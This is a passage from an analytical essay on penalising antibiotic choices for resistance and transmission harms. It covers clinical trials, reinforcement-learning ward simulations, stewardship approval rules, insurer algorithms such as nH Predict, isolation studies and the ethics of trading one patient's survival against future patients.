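If doctors consult a program only when they have time, they may not use it for patients in shock, for whom they have the least time. Its results would then provide little evidence of how its penalty for resistance works in an emergency.

A later trial, registered by Clalit Health Services, tested TREAT more strictly. It randomly assigned 600 patients, including people in septic shock, to usual care or to TREAT combined with a rapid test for bacterial DNA in the blood. Doctors had to follow TREAT's advice, including advice to give no antibiotic, unless they could justify not doing so. Staff ran the DNA test once a day and reported the result at 5 p.m., so many patients in shock would have needed their first drug long before the result arrived. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. Even with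 results, 600 patients would be too few to show whether advice to withhold antibiotics had caused deaths, unless the harm was very large.

### A simulated ward with heavier penalties

A simulation can raise the penalty for resistance to levels that would be unethical to try on patients. Lee and Liu did this in a simulated ward of 200 patients, where a prescriber trained by reinforcement learning chooses one of three hypothetical drugs for each patient every day for 30 days. At the start, 20% of the patients are infected, half of them mainly with resistant bacteria. Bacteria spread through direct contact within two metres and through contaminated surfaces. The prescriber's daily reward includes a penalty that grows with the share of bacteria that are resistant, both in the patient and across the ward.

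Lee and Liu's main policy used a penalty strength, $\eta$, of 0.4. They also trained policies at 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. In a ward where half of each patient's bacteria are resistant, the weighted resistance penalty for the most common type of prescriber is about 2 points per patient per day at $\eta = 0.2$, 15 at $\eta = 1.5$ and 35 at $\eta = 3.5$.

The main policy prescribed the broad drug to nearly every severely ill patient and the narrow drug to about 97% of mildly ill patients. It controlled 48.2% of infections, compared with 32.9% under random prescribing, and ended with less resistance. The policies trained at 0.2 and 1.5 also controlled more infections and ended with less resistance than two fixed rules, one that matched the drug to severity and one that banned the broad drug. The policy trained at 3.5, which almost never used the broad drug, did worse than those two policies but better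 than the fixed rules.

Lee and Liu's equations support their explanation that severe infections left without an effective drug last longer and spread further. At low numbers, resistant bacteria in the model grow by about 0.45 per day after natural clearance. The narrow drug kills them at a rate of 0.33 and the intermediate drug at 0.19, so they keep multiplying on either. Only the broad drug, at 0.50, kills them faster than they grow. A patient who has just caught 12,000 resistant bacteria falls below the model's threshold of 10,000 for active infection after about four days on the broad drug.

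However, the broad drug works very slowly in this ward. An infection that begins with 100,000 resistant bacteria would need about 46 days of treatment with the broad drug to fall below the threshold, which is longer than the simulation lasts. By day 30, a patient on the broad drug would still carry about 22,000 resistant bacteria, while a patient on the narrow drug would carry about 3.6 million. Patients shed bacteria onto surfaces in proportion to the number they carry, so by then the patient on the narrow drug would contaminate the ward about 160 times as heavily.

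It is less clear why a prescriber penalised for resistance would learn to produce more of it. With perfect training, a higher penalty could not increase the total that it penalises. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total resistance terms, before multiplication by $\eta$, under the best policies for a low penalty $\eta_1$ and a high one $\eta_2$, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the rest of their rewards. Each policy must be at least as good as the other at its own setting:

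$$A_1 - \eta_1 R_1 \ge A_2 - \eta_1 R_2, \qquad A_2 - \eta_2 R_2 \ge A_1 - \eta_2 R_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\eta_2 - \eta_1)(R_1 - R_2) \ge 0$, so $R_2$ cannot exceed $R_1$. Either the training at 3.5 missed the best policy, or the prescriber lowered resistance early in the month but left it higher on day 30, the day for which Lee and Liu report the level.

The model's measure of resistance could encourage the second mistake. In a moderately ill patient who starts with 100,000 susceptible and 1,000 resistant bacteria, about 15,500 susceptible and 1,130 resistant bacteria remain after one day on the narrow drug. On the broad drug, about 10,700 and 950 remain. The broad drug leaves fewer bacteria of both kinds, but the resistant share is 8.1%, compared with 6.8% on the narrow drug. Because the penalty depends on the share, it is larger for the broad drug, even though that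 drug leaves fewer resistant bacteria. If the penalty is set high enough, it could outweigh the reward for clearing the infection. Lee and Liu warn that a lower average share need not mean fewer resistant bacteria, but they did not test a penalty based on the number of resistant bacteria.

The good results at lower penalties are also partly due to the design, because built-in bonuses and deductions for using the broad drug meant the prescriber did not have to learn that severe illness calls for it. Lee and Liu trained only one policy at each setting, so chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the gap. When they varied transmission and mutation rates by 20%, the main policy's final resistant share stayed between 46% and 50%. They did not vary how well each drug kills resistant bacteria, which matters most to the result at the highest penalty.

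### A simulator that counts future patients

Lee and Blumberg's abx_amr_simulator, released in March 2026, uses a single parameter, $\lambda$, to weigh the patient against the community, and it lets the prescriber withhold treatment. The simulator would be suitable for testing how much weight on the community is too much, but the main experiments so far haven't included such a test.

*Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* (2026) used the simulator to compare learned policies with a fixed rule meant to resemble ordinary prescribing. It set $\lambda$ to 0 throughout, so the reward included no direct penalty for resistance. The learned policies still had an incentive to limit resistance, because resistance lowered the reward from treating later patients.

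The most successful prescribers picked from a library of simple, hand-written rules, such as treating only high-risk patients, rather than choosing drugs directly, and they could switch rules as conditions changed. When they could tell high-risk from low-risk patients, they learned to treat the high-risk patients and withhold antibiotics from the low-risk ones, and resistance settled at a lower level. In the hardest test, with unreliable patient information and delayed reports of resistance, they still kept resistance low, while the fixed rule drove it to its maximum.

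This simulation is good evidence that a system can protect antibiotics without a separate penalty, provided that it accounts for the patients who will need them later. It does not show that withholding antibiotics was safe for the low-risk patients, because some of them would have had bacterial infections and the simulator measures success in points rather than deaths. Prescribers trained with exaggerated differences in risk did slightly better than those given accurate ones, but exaggerating the differences in a hospital would mean understating some patients' risk.

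The simulator may also make restraint look more useful than it is, because simulated resistance fades once prescribing stops. Real cuts in prescribing have had mixed results, and Lee and Blumberg list irreversible resistance among their planned additions. The simulator also calculates the community penalty from reported resistance, not its true level. If $\lambda$ is above 0 and reports are a year old, a prescriber may be penalised for resistance that has since fallen or go unpenalised while it rises.

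### When preserving antibiotics becomes the goal

*Comparing optimization criteria in antibiotic allocation protocols* (Jamieson-Lane, Friedrich and Blasius, 2022) uses a simpler model to examine what happens when slowing resistance takes priority over curing patients. The model represents a ward with two antibiotics and bacteria that may resist neither, one or both. An infection takes an average of ten days to clear on its own and two and a half with a suitable drug. Because some patients leave before their infection clears, an untreated patient stays on the ward infected for about six days and a treated one for about two. Each untreated patient therefore has nearly three times as long to infect others. Lee and Liu proposed the same cause for their result.

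A hospital that judged its policy only by how long it delayed resistance would count giving no antibiotics as a success. If nobody in this ward received them, bacteria resistant to both drugs would gain no advantage and might never take over. But every infection would last as long as if those bacteria had already taken over, and patients would be slightly worse off, because susceptible bacteria spread about 2% more easily in the model than doubly resistant ones.

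Jamieson-Lane and colleagues found that criteria aimed mainly at slowing resistance harm patients in both the short and the long term. They often favour treatment policies that leave patients worse off than the resistance would. The alternative that the researchers propose multiplies the number of extra uninfected patients, compared with a ward where resistance has already taken over, by the time until such resistance arrives:

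$$(\bar{X} - \bar{X}_{AB})\,T.$$

Suppose that 50 patients on a ward would be free of infection after resistance takes over. A policy that keeps 70 patients free of infection for 10 years scores 200. A policy that keeps only 55 free of infection but delays resistance for 30 years scores 150. A policy that keeps 45 free of infection gets a negative score, however long the drugs last.

In Jamieson-Lane and colleagues' model, giving both drugs to every infected patient worked well by several measures under a wide range of assumptions, partly because it cleared bacteria resistant to one drug before they could become resistant to the other. This result does not justify giving everyone two antibiotics, because the model leaves out the drugs' effects on harmless bacteria elsewhere in the body, which are a large part of the ecological harm of broad treatment. Jamieson-Lane and colleagues advise using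 more detailed models for treatment recommendations.

In *An optimization model for antibiotic use* (Massad, Burattini and Coutinho, 2008), heavier use leads to more deaths from resistant strains, while lighter use leads to more deaths from infections that the drugs could have cured. The best level of use lies in between, and a penalty helps only while it moves prescribing towards that level.

TREAT's randomised trial shows that a system that penalises resistance can improve coverage and reduce broad-spectrum use at the same time. The evidence that a heavier penalty can damage both goals comes from models. In Lee and Liu's simulated ward, that result depends on the broad drug being the only one that can shrink a resistant infection. Real hospitals have bacteria like that, including those that resist cefazolin but not piperacillin-tazobactam. Withholding the active drug from the man with septic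 shock could therefore endanger nearby patients as well as him. None of these studies identifies the point at which a penalty begins to do harm in a real hospital, and that point would differ between wards with different bacteria.

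## Restriction, cost and isolation rules that delayed care

People penalised treatments for harm to others long before software did. Hospitals make doctors ask permission for some antibiotics, governments and insurers refuse care they think costs too much, and infection-control teams isolate some patients. Because these rules applied to real patients, they provide evidence that simulations cannot. Some of the rules did serious harm, while in other cases researchers looked for harm and found none.

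### Asking permission for an antibiotic

Many hospitals restrict certain antibiotics, so doctors must get approval from a pharmacist or an infection specialist before prescribing them. This is meant to limit antibiotic resistance, but it may delay a patient's treatment. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* reports that 79% of the American children's programmes it covered required approval for at least some drugs. Of those programmes, 92% restricted carbapenems.

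The wait matters most in septic shock, where each hour without an active drug causes about 0.5 to 2 extra deaths per hundred infected patients. Suppose doctors request a carbapenem for 100 such patients, approval takes an hour, and the approver refuses a quarter of the requests without harming anyone. At the earlier estimates of one death from resistance per 65 to 280 carbapenem courses, the 25 refusals would prevent 0.1 to 0.4 deaths, while the delay would cause at least 0.5. In sepsis without shock, where an hour's delay causes 0 to 0.5 deaths per hundred, the same rule could prevent more deaths than it causes.

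Trials of antibiotic stewardship, meaning hospital programmes to improve prescribing, found no increase in deaths. The 2017 Cochrane review by Davey and colleagues, *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, pooled 28 randomised trials with 15,827 patients, and 11% died in both the stewardship and comparison groups. It also found one randomised trial and six other studies that raised concerns about restrictive rules delaying treatment and damaging trust between infection specialists and ward teams. Davey and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate-certainty for deaths and low-certainty for delays.

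The result on deaths is strong evidence that stewardship as a whole does not cause many deaths. The confidence interval, rounded to whole percentage points, runs from one point fewer deaths to no difference, which rules out an increase of more than about half a point. It is weaker evidence on approval rules for patients in shock, because the trials that measured whether doctors followed prescribing policy mainly tested advice and feedback, and some stewardship trials exclude critically ill patients. An increase of half a point would be one death per 200 patients, about 30 times the average harm from resistance per course, so the trials cannot show whether these programmes prevent more deaths than they cause.

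In the trials that Cochrane reviewed, stewardship raised the share of patients treated according to policy from 43% to 58% and shortened treatment by about two days, from an average of 11 days. Patients probably also left hospital about a day earlier. The effect on resistance, which the rules are meant to reduce, is much less certain. Resistant Gram-negative bacteria fell by a median of 13% in 11 studies, but the middle half of the results ranged from a 35% fall to a 25% rise. *C. difficile* infections fell by a median of 49% in seven studies. The evidence for both results was of very low certainty.

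Many hospitals have changed their rules so that approval does not hold up the first dose. Among the American children's programmes that required approval, 61% let doctors start a restricted drug overnight and then seek permission to continue it. To prevent delays, a Chinese hospital described in *Effect of Financially Punished Audit and Feedback in a Pediatric Setting* released restricted drugs between midnight and 8 a.m. and reviewed them in the morning. During staffed hours, an approver who refused a request had to suggest another drug.

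Even with these arrangements, later doses can be delayed. *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* describes a 1,158-bed American hospital where doctors could order provisional doses of some restricted drugs. The researchers checked for interruptions, defined as a delay of at least 90 minutes in the next dose after the provisional ones. A hospital that measured only the time to the first dose would miss these delays.

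Approval rules may also be unnecessary where advice works. Cochrane found that restriction and support for doctors each improved compliance with policy, and that restriction worked better when combined with support. *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients*, a 2026 review that favours supporting doctors, repeats both the reassuring finding on deaths and the concern about delays. A specialist can advise on the drug while the nurse is giving it to the man with septic shock, without delaying his treatment.

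### A substitution that harmed kidneys

In 2008, the Scottish Antimicrobial Prescribing Group recommended that health boards throughout Scotland restrict antibiotics with a high risk of causing *C. difficile* infection. The infection spreads between patients, so the restriction was meant to protect other patients on the ward as well as the one taking the drug. The restriction seemed to have almost no downside in surgery, where doctors give antibiotics to prevent infection and have several drugs to choose from. *Antimicrobial prophylaxis with teicoplanin plus gentamicin in primary total joint arthroplasty* notes that no regimen for joint replacement is known to be better than another, and that many British hospitals stopped using cephalosporins because of *C. difficile*.

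In June 2010, NHS Grampian, the health board for north-east Scotland, changed the antibiotics it gave to patients having a fracture fixed or a joint replaced after an injury. It replaced flucloxacillin or co-amoxiclav with a combination of flucloxacillin and gentamicin, a drug that can damage the kidneys. *Investigating Orthopaedic Surgical Prophylaxis Changes and Post-operative Acute Kidney Injury (AKI)* (Marwick, Sneddon and colleagues, 2017) examined 3,870 of these operations from before and after the change. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, increased by 0.28 cases per 100 operations each month after the change. After two years the rate was 150% higher than expected (95% confidence interval 25% to 250%). Together these figures imply about 11 cases per 100 operations instead of 4.5.

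In 2014, Bell and colleagues reported a similar result from Tayside, another Scottish region. Kidney injury after orthopaedic surgery rose by 94% when hospitals replaced cefuroxime with flucloxacillin and gentamicin. Most cases were mild, but some patients had more severe and lasting damage. Kidney injury did not increase significantly after other types of surgery.

Neither study assigned patients to drugs at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The comparison group in Grampian makes this less likely, because patients having planned joint replacements there switched to cefuroxime instead of gentamicin, and their 5,475 operations showed no significant change in kidney injury. The gradual rise among injured patients is harder to explain, since a drug that harms kidneys should cause a jump as soon as everyone switches to it. Either surgeons adopted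 the policy slowly or another trend also contributed.

Gentamicin may be safe in other circumstances. *Expanded gram-negative antimicrobial prophylaxis reduces surgical site infection in orthopedic surgery* found no difference in kidney injury or *C. difficile* infection when one centre added gentamicin to its standard drugs, and fewer wound infections after hip-fracture repair. The study did not look for hearing damage or later resistance. The Scottish group was originally right to worry about *C. difficile*, which can kill, but in 2012 it advised hospitals to move away from the gentamicin policy. Marwick and colleagues concluded that their results supported the reversal.

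A system that compared these drugs only on how well they prevent infection would make the same mistake. It would treat them as nearly equivalent, so even a tiny penalty for *C. difficile* would decide the choice. If kidney injury and *C. difficile* infection were equally harmful, the switch would have had to prevent one *C. difficile* infection for every 15 operations to offset the extra kidney injuries in Grampian.

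### Tuberculosis that cost too much to treat

Cost penalties have left people without effective treatment. In the 1990s, the World Health Organization (WHO) promoted a standard six-month course of cheap drugs for tuberculosis in poor countries. That course often fails against multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which resists the two most important drugs, isoniazid and rifampicin. The drugs that could treat it cost thousands of dollars per patient, compared with tens of dollars for the standard course. In the mid-1990s, WHO held that poor countries could not afford them. Many patients received further courses of drugs their bacteria already resisted.

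Defenders of the policy had a serious argument. If a resistant case costs 100 times as much to treat as an ordinary one, a health ministry with a fixed budget can cure far more people by treating the ordinary cases first. Treating those cases well also prevents new resistance, and careless use of the reserve drugs in clinics would spread resistance to them.

The charity Partners In Health and its Peruvian sister organisation began treating resistant cases in the poor northern districts of Lima in 1996. Mitnick and colleagues reported the results for the first 75 patients in 2003. Of the 66 who completed at least four months of treatment, 55 (83%) were probably cured and five died. The cure rate among all 75 patients was at least 73%. The study had no control group, so the exact number of lives saved is unknown, but standard treatment had already failed repeatedly in many of these patients,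 and they had little chance of recovering without the reserve drugs.

WHO changed its policy. In 2000 it helped set up the Green Light Committee, which gave approved programmes access to the reserve drugs at reduced prices, and by 2006 its global strategy included treating resistant disease. The prices of some of these drugs fell by more than 90%. The original calculation had treated prices as fixed, although they were high partly because the policy kept demand low. It also gave too little weight to the people whom untreated patients would infect with resistant bacteria. A clinical system can repeat these mistakes if it bases its cost penalty on today's drug price or leaves out transmission.

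The budget argument still holds when the price is fixed and the money would otherwise save more people. A system can apply it properly only if it has information on what else the money would buy. Penalizing the expensive drug does not by itself move money to other patients.

### Predicted days of care

An American insurer's algorithm is a recent and disputed example. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to cover people, most of them over 65. After a hospital stay, many members need weeks of nursing and rehabilitation, which the plans can refuse to cover or stop covering. UnitedHealth, which owns the largest group of these plans, used a tool called nH Predict, built by its subsidiary naviHealth. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others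 and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

Turning a predicted length of stay into a target can limit care even without an explicit penalty for cost. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for anyone who recovered more slowly than similar patients. If it applied to the average across a staff member's patients, shorter stays had to offset each longer one.

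The lawsuit that brought the tool to wide attention is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His plan covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing by both sides, they allege that UnitedHealth made nurses and doctors follow the tool's estimates precisely. UnitedHealth replied there that physician medical directors, not AI, made the decisions. Its subsidiary Optum has said that nH Predict is a care-support tool and does not decide claims, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

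The 90% error rate that news stories often give for the tool comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that is two appeals and about 1.8 reversals. The other 998 denials could all have been right or all wrong, so on these figures the error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 100%.

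Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers or reviewers reversed roughly 300,000 denials, or about one in ten. This count may include correct decisions that were reversed because of new paperwork, and it presumably misses some patients who were wrongly refused but never appealed. The figures cover all kinds of care and do not isolate the effect of algorithms.

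The best evidence about UnitedHealth itself comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. According to Axios (2024), the rate rose each year while the company was introducing automated processes. The rise is good evidence that the company became stricter, but it does not show how much of the change was due to the tool rather than other policy changes, or how many patients became sicker or died because their care ended.

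### What the courts and regulators require

The case may not settle the medical question either. In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims and let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs propose alternative measures of damages, including the extra premiums members paid for a review process they did not get and compensation for breaches of the coverage terms. They could recover the premiums without proving that a denial had harmed anyone's health. UnitedHealth could also win if physicians formally made each decision, even if they nearly always followed the tool.

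In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers the company's expected savings and the incentives it gave staff. But the company may withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines. The order does not settle whether nH Predict decided coverage.

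A trial is at least a year away. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told both sides to propose extensions to the remaining deadlines and let UnitedHealth add the defence that customers cannot challenge rates filed with a regulator. Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denied the main allegations and said that a class action would be inappropriate.

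Federal rules already require insurers to base each coverage decision on the patient's own circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) explained in a February 2024 memo that plans may use an algorithm to help make these decisions. InsuranceNewsNet reported that an algorithm would not comply if it relied on a larger dataset instead of the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A plan may consider a predicted length of stay when deciding to end post-hospital care, but the prediction cannot be the only reason.

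A physician or another suitable health professional must also review any refusal made on medical grounds. Whiteford's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations*, a law firm's summary, adds that plans may use their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete. Those criteria must be public and based on evidence, and their clinical benefits must exceed their harms. A hidden penalty for cost would be hard to reconcile with these conditions.

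The Biden administration proposed further limits, including a ban on plans using AI in ways that discriminate against members. The Trump administration left them out of the final rule for 2026 (Patil and Graham, 2025, *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*). The earlier requirements for individual decisions and clinical review remained, but they are hard to enforce because a reviewer's signature does not show how free the reviewer was to disagree with the tool. If UnitedHealth did discipline staff for departing from the projected days, a patient could receive a clinical review whose outcome was still determined by the algorithm.

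### Isolation and the sign of the transmission penalty

Hospitals isolate patients with dangerous or resistant infections to protect other patients and staff. Isolated patients may receive less attention because staff must put on gowns and gloves before every visit. In 2003, Stelfox, Bates and Redelmeier compared 150 patients isolated for methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) in two North American hospitals with 300 similar patients who were not isolated. The isolated patients had 31 adverse events per 1,000 days, and the others had 15. At those rates, a ten-day stay would mean about one extra adverse event for every six isolated patients.

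The whole difference came from events the researchers judged preventable. Isolated patients were also more likely to have missing vital signs and to go a day without a doctor's note, which fits with staff visiting them less. However, patients with MRSA may have been sicker in ways the matching missed. Among the isolated patients, 17% died in hospital, compared with 10% of the others, but this difference could have been due to chance.

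A much larger trial, reported by Harris and colleagues in 2013, did not find the same harm. It randomly assigned half of 20 American intensive-care units to have staff wear gowns and gloves for every patient. Staff in those units entered rooms less often, 4.3 times an hour compared with 5.2, but adverse events did not increase. There were 59 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 74, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial is better evidence about the effect of gowns and gloves than the 2003 study, but it is less reassuring about isolating a few patients on an ordinary ward, where staff can more easily spend their time with everyone else.

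The trial also provides only limited support for isolation. Gowns and gloves did not significantly reduce the combined rate at which patients acquired the two resistant bacteria under study, though they did reduce the rate for MRSA alone. The case for isolation is stronger for infections that spread easily through the air, such as infectious tuberculosis, but even then a hospital can treat patients promptly while isolating them.

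Effective treatment often protects other people. In a trial of 1,763 couples, published in 2011, starting treatment early in the partner with HIV reduced transmission to the other partner by 96%. Untreated patients can also keep spreading bacteria, as they did in Lee and Liu's simulated ward. A system that penalises treatment for transmission without counting the infections it prevents can therefore penalise treatment when it should reward it.

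Suppose that taking an infectious patient to an operating theatre to drain an abscess causes an average of 0.02 infections in other people. If leaving the abscess in place keeps the patient infectious for five more days, at 0.01 infections a day, not operating causes 0.05. The operation prevents a net 0.03 infections, so its effect on transmission should raise its score. A system that counts only the exposure in theatre would penalise the operation instead. Raising that system's transmission weight to protect others would cause more infections and harm the patient.

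### When software applies the rule

Software can apply a bad rule much faster than people can. According to Potter, a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that its PxDx system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. At that rate, a doctor could deny 3,600 claims in an hour without considering any patient individually. A pharmacist who approves antibiotics by phone handles far fewer requests and may hear from the ward that the patient's blood pressure is falling.

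Software also repeats the same mistake wherever it is used. A doctor refused by one approver may persuade another, but a shared program gives every similar patient the same answer. NaviHealth, for example, served both Humana and UnitedHealth. Suppose 100 hospitals use the weight copied from the Boston bladder-infection study, and each has 100 patients a year in septic shock for whom the broader drug adds just under 13.6 percentage points of coverage. Across all the hospitals, about 140 more patients would die each year than if they had received the broader drug. Each hospital would see one or two extra deaths among more than 30, too few for its staff to notice.

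A uniform change can be easier to detect if someone combines the records. The Grampian study could compare kidney injury before and after June 2010 because the whole health board had changed its policy at once. It still needed records from four years of operations, linked to blood tests. A company that updates its penalty weight without recording the date would make that comparison much harder.

A doctor may not know that a rule has changed the treatment. A doctor whose request for an antibiotic is refused knows that the drug is restricted and can explain why this patient needs it. But if a program lists cefazolin first and the screen shows only the final score, the doctor may assume that cefazolin is most likely to work for the patient, when the program actually ranked piperacillin-tazobactam lower to protect other people.

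## Whether one patient's survival may be traded against future patients

A program that ranks piperacillin-tazobactam below cefazolin to protect other people puts the man with septic shock at risk. Showing his doctor the penalty would reveal this trade-off but not settle whether it is fair. Most people would find that question easy if only money were at stake, but resistance also kills people, so lives are at risk either way.

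The man is one identified person, and cefazolin would raise his risk of death by about 3.65 percentage points. Nobody can identify the people whom resistance will kill, and his course adds only a tiny risk for any one person. At the average harm estimated earlier, one death for every 6,200 courses, choosing piperacillin-tazobactam saves about 225 patients like him for each other person who dies from resistance. For some other drugs and patients, the number saved is much closer to the number who die, and people disagree about whether a doctor or a program may make such a trade at all.

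### What a doctor owes the patient

Many doctors believe that the patient in front of them comes first. By accepting a patient, a doctor takes on a duty they do not owe to strangers. The patient relies on that duty and is usually too ill, or knows too little medicine, to check that the doctor is keeping it. A doctor who withheld an effective drug for the sake of others would betray that trust. *The international dimensions of antimicrobial resistance* adds that doctors became the gatekeepers of antibiotics because choosing the right drug takes skill, not mainly to ration them.

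Chelsea Modlin, an infectious disease physician, defends a version of this view in the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Antimicrobial Stewardship* (2024). Modlin argues that doctors must prescribe antibiotics when a bacterial infection is nearly certain and must not when they don't suspect one. In between, they may do either, and should weigh the drug's benefits against its harms to the same patient.

Modlin's example is COVID-19, in which about 7% of hospital patients also had a bacterial infection. On an admittedly subjective scale, treating a bacterial infection scores 100 and leaving one untreated scores −150. Giving a needless antibiotic scores −20 and avoiding one scores 5. The expected score is −11.6 with antibiotics and −5.9 without, so withholding them is better for the patient, regardless of the effect on anyone else. With these values, antibiotics become the better choice once the chance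 of a bacterial infection exceeds about 9%. Cultures confirmed an infection in 35% of the Toronto patients with suspected sepsis.

A doctor who puts the patient first still has duties to other people. In the same issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics, Travis Rieder and Modlin contrast prescribing antibiotics with burning fossil fuel. One person's emissions make no noticeable difference to anyone, but a patient can pass resistant bacteria to relatives and hospital roommates. They conclude that doctors have a strict duty not to expose those people to needless risk. The risk from treating septic shock is not needless, so this duty gives no reason to withhold the man's drug. But the duty to put one's patient first offers little guidance when the person who might catch the resistant strain is also that doctor's patient.

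### Counting every death equally

On the impartial view, a death matters equally whoever dies and whenever it happens, so a doctor should choose the treatment that leads to the fewest deaths overall, even if the doctor's own patient does worse. In *Developing moral AI to support decision-making about antimicrobial use*, Bolton, Badea and colleagues favour a utilitarian approach for antibiotic decision systems, one that judges an action by its effect on everyone's well-being. Their earlier draft left the choice of ethical framework more open.

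Bolton and colleagues apply the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's checklist for rating an action by seven features, including how intense its effects are, how certain they are and how many people they reach. They rate starting an antibiotic as "highly positive" for intensity, because it may save the patient's life, but as "immense negative utility" for the number of people affected, because resistance may harm everyone. They infer that prescribing is justified only if the patient gains more than everyone else loses. They think this would require a "utility monster", an imaginary being who gains more from an action than everyone else combined, and consider such a patient improbable.

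Taken literally, this argument would rule out nearly all antibiotic treatment, which Bolton and colleagues do not propose. It wrongly compares one patient's gain with the total harm of resistance, when one course adds only a tiny part of that harm. Bolton and colleagues rate certainty as neutral because they lack information, and suggest that AI models could supply the missing estimates. Even rough estimates change the answer, since piperacillin-tazobactam, compared with no antibiotic, prevents about 580 times as many deaths among patients like the man as it causes among other people. A designer who turned the checklist's ratings into a score without adding probabilities would create a penalty that overrides life-saving treatment.

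Some people reject the impartial view because they doubt that future people can have claims on us. *The Ethical Significance of Antimicrobial Resistance* treats this as an open question, and points out that preserving antibiotics means accepting a risk to a present patient for an uncertain later benefit. A designer can justify some penalty for resistance without settling that question, because resistance is already killing people.

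### Rules that society sets in advance

One compromise is a two-level view, under which public bodies set the rules and doctors do the best they can for each patient within them. Public bodies should weigh everyone's interests because they answer to everyone. Doctors at the bedside are badly placed to do that because they see only one side of the trade-off and may fear blame.

Jamrozik and Heriot (2022), in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, want communities to set the conditions under which doctors may withhold antibiotics of minor or marginal benefit, and to revise them as local resistance changes. They also point out that the interests of patient and society often don't conflict. Almost a third of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals offer the patient no benefit, so patients lose nothing by not taking them.

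Rules can still impose too much risk. *Constraining the use of antibiotics* discusses an American pneumonia guideline that allowed doctors to use a macrolide alone where up to 25% of the main bacterium was resistant. Critics estimated that this would cause about one extra death per hundred people treated. Millar, who wrote the paper, considers that unacceptable when more effective treatments are available.

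A penalty weight in a program is also a rule, although it takes effect at the bedside. On the two-level view, a hospital should therefore publish and defend the weight as it would a guideline. A developer who sets it privately makes a public decision without the authority to do so.

Stewardship demands the least of patients when it only refines their treatment. Olivia Kates, introducing the AMA Journal of Ethics issue, describes this as making small adjustments when a doctor has several "at least passable options". On this view, the duty to the patient determines which drugs are acceptable, and the interests of others affect only the choice among them. Kates asks whether such marginal changes are enough, given the scale of resistance. They might achieve a lot, since Bucheeri and colleagues' algorithm found a narrower drug for nearly half of the Toronto patients with no visible loss of active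 treatment. The hard part is deciding how much worse a drug can be and still count as acceptable.

### Whether small claims add up

Philosophers call adding together different people's gains and losses "aggregation". If all harms add up, enough headaches outweigh a death, which many people find absurd. Yet many of them would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, explains both judgements with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims, under which smaller harms count against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in severity. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* credits the philosopher Frances Kamm with first outlining this position in 2007.

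Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes a test for which harms are close enough in severity to be weighed against each other. We should count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with that person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We could sympathise with a future patient dying of an untreatable infection who wanted to come before the man with septic shock, but not with a taxpayer who wanted to let him die to save a penny.

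Deaths from resistance can therefore count against the man's survival, but small costs cannot, however many people share them. Some published estimates of the cost of resistance consist mainly of hospital bills. Under Voorhoeve's principle, a system scoring treatments for septic shock should leave those bills out unless the money would otherwise treat other people with serious illnesses, as it might have in the tuberculosis programmes.

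T. M. Scanlon's contractualism leads to a similar limit. In this theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. A principle has to be justifiable to each person separately, so small benefits to many people cannot together justify a serious harm to one. When the harms to individuals are comparable, the number of people on each side can decide the matter.

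Millar concludes from this theory that doctors should use antibiotics to prevent a "substantial risk of irretrievable harm" to patients or their contacts. A risk is substantial if it exceeds those we tolerate in daily life. Millar cites as a guide the British safety regulator, which treats a 1 in 1,000 risk of death as tolerable for people who consent to it and 1 in 10,000 for people who do not. If inactive treatment causes ten extra deaths per hundred patients in shock, losing even one percentage point of coverage adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and cefazolin would add a risk of 1 in 27.

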